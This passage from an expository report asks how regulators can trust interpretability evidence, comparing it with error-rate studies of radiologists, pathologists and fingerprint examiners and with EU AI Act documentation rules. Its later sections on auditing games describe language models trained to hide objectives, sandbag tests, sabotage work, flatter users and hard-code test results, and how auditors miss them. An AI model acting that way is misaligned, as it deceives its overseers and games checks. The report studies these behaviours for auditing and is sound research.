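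This calculation depends on how long a direction is after part of it is removed. Wu and colleagues left it shortened, but Makelov and colleagues' definition of patching requires restoring its length to one. With the length restored, unit 3 keeps its full effect, but so does the suspect direction. The output is a single number that only one direction can influence, so trimming reduces every direction to that one. The test therefore cannot separate good directions from bad ones in the copying network, though it can in GPT-2, where the MLP block writes 768 numbers.

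Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2, where only 4% of answers switched. They took this as a failure to find anything, and warned that the logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and an intervention lowers it to 50.25%, the logit difference halves while the behaviour stays the same. This is correct, but GPT-2 starts from a much stronger preference, with average odds of about 33 to 1. A 47% reduction in the logit difference would lower those odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component can matter without changing the answer on its own.

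The dispute is partly about what counts as a mechanism. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as evidence of hidden causal structure in the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP block might contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel out. They find this unlikely because the effect does not depend on the block's learned weights. They also expect such directions in most MLP blocks between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of these blocks took part in the task.

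For a safety case about how a model normally behaves, Makelov and colleagues' distinction matters more than the name. A monitor placed on the sum of units 1 and 2 would work on ordinary inputs, where the sum equals the input. But disabling both units to remove the behaviour would have no effect. Makelov and colleagues describe a similar gap between control and location in methods that edit a fact in a language model. Such an edit can succeed in a layer that does not store the fact, because it can activate a dormant pathway there.

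### Comparing a part with the whole

Two later studies make the problem easier to detect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of a learned direction with the effect of patching the entire activity at the same place. The second patch involves no training, so nobody can have tuned it to produce a large effect. They proved that, as a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole:

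$$\text{effect of the whole} \approx \text{effect of the direction} + \text{effect of everything else}$$

A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the rest of the activation pushes the output the opposite way. In GPT-2's MLP block, the whole activation had an effect of −8% and the learned direction 47%, so the rest would have an effect of about −55%. The direction in the residual stream also exceeded the whole activation, by 17 percentage points, so part of its effect may come from how it was trained, even though Makelov and colleagues accepted it.

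Tanyel and Ayvaz found such excesses in most of the places they tested. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole rather than to make the desired answer as likely as possible. They do not claim to settle whether the remaining effects are illusions. But a company that reports a large effect from a trained direction should also report the effect of the whole.

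Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions had relied on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distributed alignment search found the kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect, and 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on them. Checking whether the patched activity looked unusual did not expose these cases, and two common measures of unusualness did worse than guessing on this task.

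The researchers had more success with a test that forced every later neuron back into its range on ordinary prompts and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range, which supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about how common the problem is. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one task, but only when they barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

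These figures may be too low, because the test often missed planted pathways in which each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination of values was unusual. An intervention can also look harmless on one set of prompts but change the model's behaviour on another, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows with a small example. The paper recommends repeating interventions in different contexts, which for a regulator would include the one where the company plans to use the model.

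## How medicine and forensic science test expert readers

Even after a well-designed intervention, someone has to judge what the result means, and a regulator will often have to rely on an expert to do so. Radiologists, pathologists and fingerprint examiners also judge images that no fixed rule can fully interpret. For a long time, they and the public mostly took their reliability for granted. Researchers eventually measured it by giving many readers the same images.

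### Radiologists who disagreed with themselves

In the 1940s, the US Veterans Administration wanted to know which type of chest X-ray was best for detecting tuberculosis. *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023) describes how five readers evaluated hundreds of images for a comparison published in 1947. No type of X-ray proved best, but the extent of the readers' disagreement shocked the profession. The radiologist Henry Garland confirmed the problem in *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures* (1949). Together, the two reports showed that readers differed from one another in about 30% of cases and from their own earlier readings in about 20%.

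When two readers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* therefore separates discrepancies from errors. To count errors, researchers need a reference standard, which is the best available answer for each case, such as the result of a biopsy. They can then calculate two numbers:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{ill people the reader flags}}{\text{all ill people}}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{\text{healthy people the reader clears}}{\text{all healthy people}}$$

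Garland explained why sensitivity and specificity both matter in *Studies on the accuracy of diagnostic procedures* (1959). Suppose that 10 of 100 chest films show disease, and that a reader misses three of these and sees disease in two of the other 90. The reader makes only five mistakes in 100 films, but misses 30% of the patients the screening was meant to find. Sensitivity is 70% and specificity is 98%, which is about how well real radiologists did.

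Published error rates in radiology depend on which images are counted. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives a rate of 33% for films that contain an abnormality, but about 4% for the mix of normal and abnormal images in ordinary practice.

Readers also used words differently. Garland's contemporaries disagreed about whether a lesion was "soft" or "hard". In 1993, the American College of Radiology introduced a standard vocabulary for mammograms, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Every report ends with a numbered category. Category 3, "probably benign", means the chance of cancer is at most 2%, and usually leads to another scan some months later. Category 4 means the finding is suspicious enough for a biopsy.

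Two radiologists can still put the same mammogram in different categories. But a clinic can now check whether its radiologists use category 3 correctly by counting how many of the patients they put in it turned out to have cancer. Clinics couldn't do this with reports that only advised caution.

### When most positive findings are wrong

A positive finding can be more likely wrong than right even when the reader has high sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a reader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% reads the X-rays of 10,000 people. The table compares a screening programme, where 1% of people are ill, with a clinic, where 50% are.

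| | Screening programme | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 100 | 5,000 |
| Ill people the reader flags | 90 | 4,500 |
| Healthy people the reader flags | 495 | 250 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 15% | 95% |

The reader is equally skilled in both places. In the screening programme, however, there are so many healthy people that 5% of them far outnumber the ill. If *p* is the proportion of people who are ill, the share of positive findings that are correct is

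$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p)}$$

An expert who searches a language model for dangerous features has a harder task than the screening radiologist. Suppose that 100 of a million features are involved in deception, and that the expert has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The expert would correctly flag 90 features and wrongly flag about 10,000. A regulator who hears only that the expert is "99% accurate" on harmless features would badly overestimate the chance that a flagged feature is involved in deception.

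### Pathologists and the reference standard

A biopsy can resolve an unclear mammogram, but a pathologist has to interpret the biopsy. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) tested 115 American pathologists on 240 breast biopsies. Each pathologist read 60 cases, one slide per case, giving 6,900 diagnoses in total.

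Three internationally recognised experts set the reference standard. They first diagnosed every case separately, and all three agreed on 75% of the cases. They settled the rest by discussion. The table shows how often the pathologists' diagnoses and the experts' own first diagnoses matched the final diagnosis.

| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists | Experts before discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, without atypia | 87% | 91% |
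| Atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer) | 48% | 80% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |
| All cases | 75% | 90% |

Agreement was lowest for atypia, which lies between clearly benign tissue and carcinoma in situ. Elmore and colleagues point out that the appearance of tissue varies continuously and that pathologists impose the boundaries between categories. A different category can mean unnecessary treatment or a missed warning for the patient. Agreement in daily work is probably higher than the overall figure of 75%, because atypia made up 30% of the test cases but only 4% to 10% of real biopsies.

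The researchers acknowledge they had no evidence that the expert panel's reference diagnoses predicted patients' later health any better than the other pathologists' diagnoses did. The 48% therefore measures agreement with the panel, and nobody knows how much of the disagreement was error. Replacing the panel's diagnosis with the pathologists' most common one in 17 disputed cases made little difference to the result. But if the whole profession draws a diagnostic boundary in the wrong place, neither standard would reveal it.

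### Fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint researchers can avoid this problem by taking prints from known people. Examiners compare a latent print, left by accident on a surface, with a clear print from a known person. They may report that the prints come from the same source or from different sources, or that the comparison is inconclusive. They can also reject the latent print as unusable.

People had used fingerprints in criminal cases for over a century before anyone tested examiners on a large scale. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. In 520 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. To make the other 224 difficult, the researchers searched a database of 58 million people for similar prints from different fingers.

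The examiners wrongly declared a match in six of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same person. Ulery and colleagues give several reasons for the difference, including that examiners regard a false match as the worse error. The participants were mostly volunteers and knew they were taking a test, so the results may not apply to every laboratory.

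In a second study, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 of the examiners about seven months later. The examiners repeated 89% of their matches and 90% of their exclusions, and most of the changed decisions became inconclusive. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) traced disagreements between examiners partly to their individual thresholds for reaching a conclusion. As with atypia, readers who see much the same thing may still classify it differently.

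### What readers know about the case

In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to an innocent American, whom the authorities then detained. An international committee concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting what one already suspects, had contributed to the error.

In 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues used the Madrid error in an experiment. They gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. The examiners did not recognise the prints and were told, falsely, that they came from the Madrid case. Three now reported that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one repeated the original verdict.

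Five people are a very small sample, and the hint was unusually strong. But chance is unlikely to explain the result. If each examiner had an 11% probability of changing a match without any hint, as in the 2012 retest, the probability that at least four of the five would do so is below 1 in 1,000. This assumes the prints were no harder than those in the retest.

Knowing the outcome affects radiologists too. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a 1993 study of mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers who did not know about the later findings saw signs of cancer in 41% of cases, while those who knew saw them in 75%. Some of the additional signs may have been real, since it helps to know where to look. But the 75% does not show how many cancers a radiologist could have found at the time.

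### Valid in principle and valid in practice

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised President Obama, reviewed several forensic methods in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). It distinguished two questions:

- **Foundational validity** means that a method can work in principle. Studies must show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with measured error rates that are acceptable for its intended use.
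- **Validity as applied** means that a particular examiner can use the method reliably and did so in the case at hand.

Researchers can separately test each step of a precisely defined method, such as the DNA analysis of a single person's sample, but they cannot inspect the steps in an examiner's judgment. For methods that rely on such judgment, PCAST therefore asked for "black-box" studies, in which many examiners answer many questions and researchers count the errors. It held that neither experience nor professional certification could replace these studies.

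Fingerprint analysis passed the first test. After leaving out inconclusive answers, PCAST estimated a false positive rate of 1 in 604 from the study by Ulery and colleagues, and said it could be as high as 1 in 306. A study by another laboratory suggested a rate of 1 in 24, possibly as high as 1 in 18. Bitemark analysis failed because examiners could not even agree on which injuries were human bites. For matching bullets to a particular gun, PCAST found only one suitable study and wanted at least one more.

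A method that passes the first test can still fail the second, because an examiner may lack skill, be biased by knowing too much about the case, or be working with a print much worse than those in the studies. PCAST wanted examiners to disclose their proficiency test results and whether they had known other facts about the case.

Replies to PCAST were often hostile. According to Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law (2016), a blog that followed the debate, the National District Attorneys Association accused PCAST of usurping the courts' role. PCAST had written that it was advising only on scientific standards and that the courts alone decide whether to admit evidence.

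PCAST (2017) answered other objections in an addendum. The Department of Justice had claimed that the council overlooked many relevant studies, but when PCAST asked for them, the department eventually said that it had none to add. PCAST also examined more than 400 papers that respondents cited. Hair examiners conceded that their error rate was unknown but argued that this did not make their discipline less scientific. PCAST disagreed and pointed to an FBI study in which DNA tests contradicted 11% of the hair matches from real cases.

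Fingerprint specialists feared that a demand for black-box studies would take money from research into how examiners reach decisions, which could eventually replace subjective methods with objective ones. PCAST agreed that such research was now the better investment for fingerprints, but only because black-box studies had already measured how well examiners performed. The specialists also compared themselves to doctors, who often act on experience without firm evidence. PCAST replied that a doctor acts for the patient's benefit and with the patient's consent, which is not true of an expert who testifies against a defendant.

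Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) later supplied some of the missing evidence in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*. They tested 173 volunteer examiners and estimated false positive rates of 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases.

### When experience produces skill

The council's position leaves open why some experts become reliable and others do not. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, approached this question from opposite sides. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose intuition served them well. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

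1. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that reliably indicate what is going on.
2. The expert must have had enough practice to learn these cues, with feedback that is quick and unambiguous.

Some nurses in intensive care can tell that a newborn has an infection before the blood test shows it. They can learn to do this because infections produce early signs and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. Long-term political forecasters have no such regularities to learn from. Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century doctor was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands.

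Fingerprint examiners seem to meet the first condition better than the second. Ridge patterns are stable, but examiners seldom learn the true answer in a real case. In the 2011 study, 85% of the examiners wrongly excluded at least one match, although 65% had said they were not aware of having made this mistake since their training.

Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy, because people feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is poor. Confidence was a little more informative in Elmore and colleagues' study, where pathologists agreed with the panel on 81% of the cases they found easy and 62% of those they found difficult. An expert's doubts can therefore help to decide which cases need a second look, but they cannot establish how often the expert is right. Skill at one task also may not extend to a related one. Auditors, for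 example, can be good at checking accounts and poor at recognising fraud.

### Blind reading and second readers

One way to limit the influence of context is to withhold it until the reader has recorded a first impression. PCAST recommended that examiners document a latent print before they see the suspect's, because FBI research had shown that, after seeing an apparent match, examiners often changed the features they had marked. *Errors in Radiology* similarly advises radiologists to look at the images before the patient's history. They should still read the history afterwards, since scars from earlier radiotherapy, for instance, can look like disease.

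Another protection is a second reader who does not know the first one's verdict. If the programme in the screening example counted only cases that both readers flagged, and the readers were equally skilled and made unrelated errors, false alarms would fall from 495 to about 25. But the programme would find only 81 of the 100 ill people instead of 90.

Different readers' errors are rarely completely independent. In Ulery and colleagues' study, examiners wrongly excluded true matches 7.5% of the time. If their errors had been independent, two examiners would both have excluded the same true match about 0.6% of the time. The researchers estimated 0.85%, which is higher because some pairs of prints misled many examiners, but still far below 7.5%. No two examiners made the same false match, so blind checking by a second examiner would probably have caught all six false matches in the study.

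Researchers showed in 1950 that a second reading reduced errors in chest X-rays, but few clinics adopted it. Lysen suggests this was partly because of cost and partly because radiologists did not want to share the work with cheaper readers from outside the profession. It was also hard to keep the two readings independent when the same doctor did both, because doctors remembered doubtful films for months. Doctors at many clinics discussed difficult images together instead.

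### Proficiency tests and published error rates

A profession's average error rate is a poor guide to any one member's. In the firearms study, a few examiners made most of the mistakes. Proficiency tests, in which examiners work on cases with known answers, are meant to identify such people. PCAST wanted these tests to be harder, part of ordinary casework, and available to outside scientists afterwards.

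Short tests often miss rare errors. An examiner with a false positive rate of 1% has a 79% chance of making no false matches in 24 comparisons of non-matching prints, about the average number per examiner in the 2011 study. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an examiner would need to complete about 300 such comparisons without a false match (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05).

Many practitioners do not know the published error rates for their field. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey in which 183 forensic examiners from several disciplines estimated how often false positives occur. Some thought false positives were impossible, and 79% could not name a source for their estimate.

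The published figures also depend on how researchers count answers. In a study of handwriting, 86 examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples from different writers and wrongly attributed them to the same person 114 times, a rate of 3.1%. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (2022), Kukucka objected that the total included inconclusive answers. Without them, the rate is 3.6%. He also wanted to count wrong answers that examiners had given only as "probable". In *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues answered that they had reported his preferred rate among several others, and that examiners say "probably" to convey weaker evidence. To compare examiners, a court or regulator therefore needs the number of answers of each kind, including the inconclusive ones.

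## Whether interpretability researchers' judgment has been tested

Researchers have tested fingerprint examiners on thousands of comparisons with known answers. Interpretability has had only a handful of comparable tests, and the largest ones tested AI agents instead of human researchers.

### Decisions that software leaves to people

In much interpretability work, software ranks the components and trains the autoencoder, and a language model writes the labels. A person still has to think of a hypothesis first and approve the labels later.

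Grouping features takes judgment too. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two features from one sparse autoencoder. One responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which the other feature covered. Both features were labeled accurately, and only when an expert compared them did the expert conclude that the autoencoder had split a single pattern at an arbitrary point.

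Finally, somebody has to decide when an explanation is complete enough. Wang and colleagues published their circuit even though their hardest test showed that it was incomplete. Lan and colleagues note that experienced practitioners may recognise a flawed experiment informally, but the field has no standard way to record or compare such assessments. A regulator therefore cannot look up how often a particular researcher has been right.

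### Games with a hidden answer

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, and to hide this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the objective.

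Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features. AI agents later played the same game, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. Interpretability therefore probably contributed a good deal, but an outside expert would need access to the model's internals to benefit from it.

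Four teams are too few to establish a success rate. If every team had the same chance of success, three successes in four attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for that chance. Every team also investigated a model that had a hidden objective, so the game could not show how often experts raise false alarms.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), many of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, added harmless models as decoys in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Two of the five models sandbagged, meaning they concealed their abilities in some tests, and the other three only had odd habits. After 160 hours of work, a team of three or four people had classified one of the five correctly. They caught one sandbagging model but missed the other and flagged all three harmless ones. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two right,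 while tossing a coin for each model would have got two and a half right on average.

This team's method for reading a model's activity correctly identified one of the sandbagging models. But it also gave false alarms, and the team found it hard to decide how far to trust it. They relied mostly on the models' answers, which misled them.

An expert at Anthropic did much better in an easier game. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's reports exposed only one saboteur, because its summaries and averages obscured the evidence from individual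 conversations. The researcher found this evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

That counts in favour of trained judgment, but the researcher judged what the models said and did, not their internals. The saboteurs also had no training in hiding what they were doing.

There appears to be no published error rate for interpretability experts. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate one from a single team. Excluding a practice round, the two games with decoys included only five harmless models on which the experts could have raised a false alarm.

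### AI agents as stand-ins

Human experts' error rate is hard to measure with these games, because nobody can replay a game after learning the answer and Anthropic considers it "near-impossible" to recruit enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics. In 2025 Anthropic therefore gave the game of Marks and colleagues to AI agents. A single agent won 13% of the time, and often failed because it stuck to its first hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so the figures may not be representative. The agents sometimes failed in ways a person would not, for example by losing track of a long investigation.

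Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained four models to show each behaviour, 56 in total, and taught them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. The agent made ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

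| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many automatically written openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| A change to the model's activity that should make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools in the table do not use the model's internals. Five tools that do use them raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

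Agents sometimes had the right evidence but failed to interpret it correctly. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. With a model that opposed AI regulation, features about AI governance helped the agents succeed in eight of 16 runs, compared with one of 16 without the autoencoder. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than generating the right one. They did not test people on these models, so human experts may be better at generating hypotheses.

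Researchers may also reach a correct hypothesis with little help from interpretability. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) examined four published cases in which researchers had used an interpretability tool to form a hypothesis about why a model behaved strangely. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone.

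### An expert who read the labels first

Kim and colleagues watched three experts, each with one to three years of experience in interpretability, examine natural features instead of planted behaviours. The features came from a sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-9b. For each feature, the experts' screen showed texts that activate it, labels from three language models, and numerical scores for each label. It also grouped similar phrases from the three labels to show where the labels overlapped. The experts had to decide whether the labels were adequate and, if not, what had gone wrong.

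One of the three experts read the phrases the models agreed on before looking at the texts. For one feature, the phrase was "missing". The expert searched the texts for this idea, found few matches and judged the labels inadequate. Looking again, the expert noticed that many texts expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the verdict. The same happened with two more features. Kim and colleagues call this anchoring, because the first phrase determined what the expert looked for.

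The other two experts formed their own hypotheses from the texts first and showed no such bias. Three people are too few to prove that the order of reading made the difference, but forensic scientists recommend examining the evidence before the context to avoid this kind of bias.

The scores hardly affected the experts' decisions. One expert ignored them, and another said they had little influence. The third used them to confirm favourable verdicts but never changed a verdict because of them.

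To assess the experts' answers, Kim and colleagues prepared reference answers for 233 features and used a measure called F1. For each diagnosis, let *P* be the share of an expert's uses of it that were right, and *R* the share of the features with that diagnosis that the expert identified. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

and averaging over all five diagnoses gives a number between 0 and 1. Each expert scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on the features they had examined personally. Together they covered all 233 features and scored 0.62, while a rule that mainly applied thresholds to the numerical scores reached only 0.36. The rule missed 90% of the features whose texts had no coherent pattern, and approved the labels of most of them.

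The experts were therefore probably right to give the scores little weight. But the reference answers came from one of the paper's authors, who had help from Claude Opus 4.8 and saw the same evidence as the experts. As with the panel in the study of breast biopsies, the results measure agreement with another reader, not accuracy. The experts agreed moderately with one another (kappa between 0.48 and 0.66), differing mainly in how strictly they judged whether a feature was well explained.

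### Planted behaviours may be too easy to find

An expert who finds planted behaviours may not find natural ones. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that researchers had trained further on one narrow subject. They compared each model's activity with that of the original model on the first few words of unrelated web pages. The difference revealed the subject. When they added this difference to the activity of a model that had learned false facts about cakes, and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about baking.

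Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, an AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of these traces, though some models then learned the planted behaviour less well.

Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The training method still had a large effect on how easily four interpretability techniques could reveal the habit, so a score on planted behaviours depends partly on how they were planted. The most realistic method, which builds the habit into part of the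 model's original training, often made it harder to find. Habits learned by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still to find.

Karvonen and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had apparently caused the error. The researchers collected many such edits, including some that made no difference, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which ones would change the behaviour.

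Three interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve these predictions, although all three had helped in games with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, which an auditor can look for, whereas a natural behaviour usually depends on something in the conversation, such as the parameter names. The tools' output typically described both the names and the error, but not the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly stated a causal connection for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

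Barez and colleagues, citing work by Karvonen, likewise conclude in their November 2026 review that current mechanistic tools do not clearly help AI agents. However, the experiment covered only tools that read activity. It excluded activation patching and other interventions because using them would have come close to making the edit rather than predicting its effect. The result is therefore a reason for caution about feature labels and descriptions, but much weaker evidence about circuits.

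### How far the comparison with diagnosis holds

Doctors and forensic scientists have shown how to test expert readers, but interpretability meets the conditions for such tests unevenly.

| Condition | Medicine and forensic science | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Someone knows the right answers | Often, from biopsies or prints of known people | Yes for planted behaviours, rarely for natural ones |
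| Test cases resemble real ones | Mostly, though tests often contain more hard cases | Doubtful |
| The signs stay the same | Yes, bodies and fingerprints change little | Only partly, because developers release new models every few months |
| Experts learn whether they were right | Sometimes in medicine, seldom with fingerprints | Seldom for claims about a model's internals |
| Many experts judge the same cases | Yes, more than 100 in some studies | No, at most four teams |

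The third condition may be the hardest to meet. An expert who learns how deception looks in one model can apply that knowledge to the next only if deception looks similar there, and Szablewski and colleagues found large differences even between models with the same behavior. Error rates would also go out of date, because a developer might replace a model before enough experts had examined it to produce one.

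AI agents could produce such figures much faster. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposes that auditing researchers aim to build tools that raise agents' scores on standard tests. The AI researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed in a comment, arguing that great science comes from new models or ontologies (basic ways of dividing up a subject), and that nobody can compare these numerically with the old ones.

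Ngo's objection is a good reason not to let test scores decide which ideas researchers pursue. A regulator has the narrower question of how often an expert's claims turn out to be true, and answering it requires checking the claims and recording the results. Ngo's objection still matters to the regulator, because an expert who found every planted behaviour could still miss dangerous behaviour if it took a form that today's concepts do not capture.

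### What cheap experiments can teach

Interpretability researchers with access to a model can change one thing and run it again as often as they like, whereas a radiologist cannot remove a shadow from a patient's lung to see whether the cough stops. Each investigation by Karvonen and colleagues' AI agent involved five to 15 experiments and cost $1 to $2. An expert could predict the result of each experiment before seeing it, and so get the quick, unambiguous feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition.

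Practice with feedback has worked for AI models. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Both improved substantially on new cases, including cases from a different source, and became about as good as Claude Opus 4.8. Models also learned to predict another model's behaviour as well as that model learned to predict its own. The skill seems to have come from the feedback rather than from special access to their own workings, which suggests that human experts could acquire it too, though the study did not test this.

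The experiments still need interpretation. A model's answers vary, so the researchers had to compare 30 answers for each version of a prompt, and they set aside behaviours that changed with trivial rewording. Editing a prompt shows which part of the input matters, but not which parts of the network respond to it. Researchers can repeat interventions on the network's internals as exactly as they can repeat prompt edits, but they may disagree about what the results mean, as they did about dormant pathways.

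A more serious difficulty is that feedback is easiest to get on the questions that least need an interpretability expert, such as those that can be settled by changing the prompt. Before releasing new models, Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. No experiment could provide a known answer to check such findings against. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a tool that fails on questions with known answers deserves less trust on questions without them. A good record on questions with known answers would count in an expert's favour, but the regulator would have to assume that the skill carries over to the others.

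## What regulators and safety cases now ask of interpretability evidence

The European Union's AI Act does not require companies to give regulators a mechanistic explanation of a model. It requires technical documentation, but the official list of what this must contain mentions neither circuits nor features. Mahale's study and the Glassbox toolkit both turn circuits into statements for this documentation, which could give the impression that the Act requires mechanistic explanations.

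### What Annex IV requires

The list in *Annex IV* (European Commission online edition) applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement. Two of its points come closest to interpretability.

Point 2(b), on the system's design, requires the developer to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices, what the system is meant to optimise and the relevance of its parameters. Such a description explains how a hand-written program reaches its answers, but not how a neural network does, because training determines the network's computation. A developer could probably satisfy point 2(b) by describing the architecture, the training objective and the data in full, without knowing how the network arrives at any answer. A strict regulator could argue that a network's "general logic" includes what it has learned,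 but the text gives little support for demanding a circuit-level explanation.

Point 2(e), on human oversight, requires the developer to assess the technical measures that deployers, the organisations using the system, need to interpret its outputs. "Interpret" has its everyday meaning here. A recruiter who sees a candidate's score of 0.7 needs to know what the score measures and how often it is wrong, not which attention heads produced it.

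A company that wanted to rely on a mechanistic finding might file it as a test under point 2(g), which calls for the testing procedures, data, metrics, and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The filing would reveal part of the specification behind the finding. A signature shows who is accountable for a report, but not whether a different metric would have led to another result.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late. It left Annex IV unchanged.

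| Duty or power | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation for AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring or law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Technical documentation for AI in products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| A person's right to an explanation of a decision (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| The Commission's power to enforce the rules for the most advanced general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |

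Smaller companies will have less to write. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million may use a simplified form.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system's output contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

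If a bank refuses someone a loan, for example, it might have to explain that a credit score decided the matter and that irregular income lowered the score. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, says explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A list of attention heads would not help the applicant challenge the refusal. The bank may also be unable to provide such a list, because it may have bought access to a model whose weights it has never seen.

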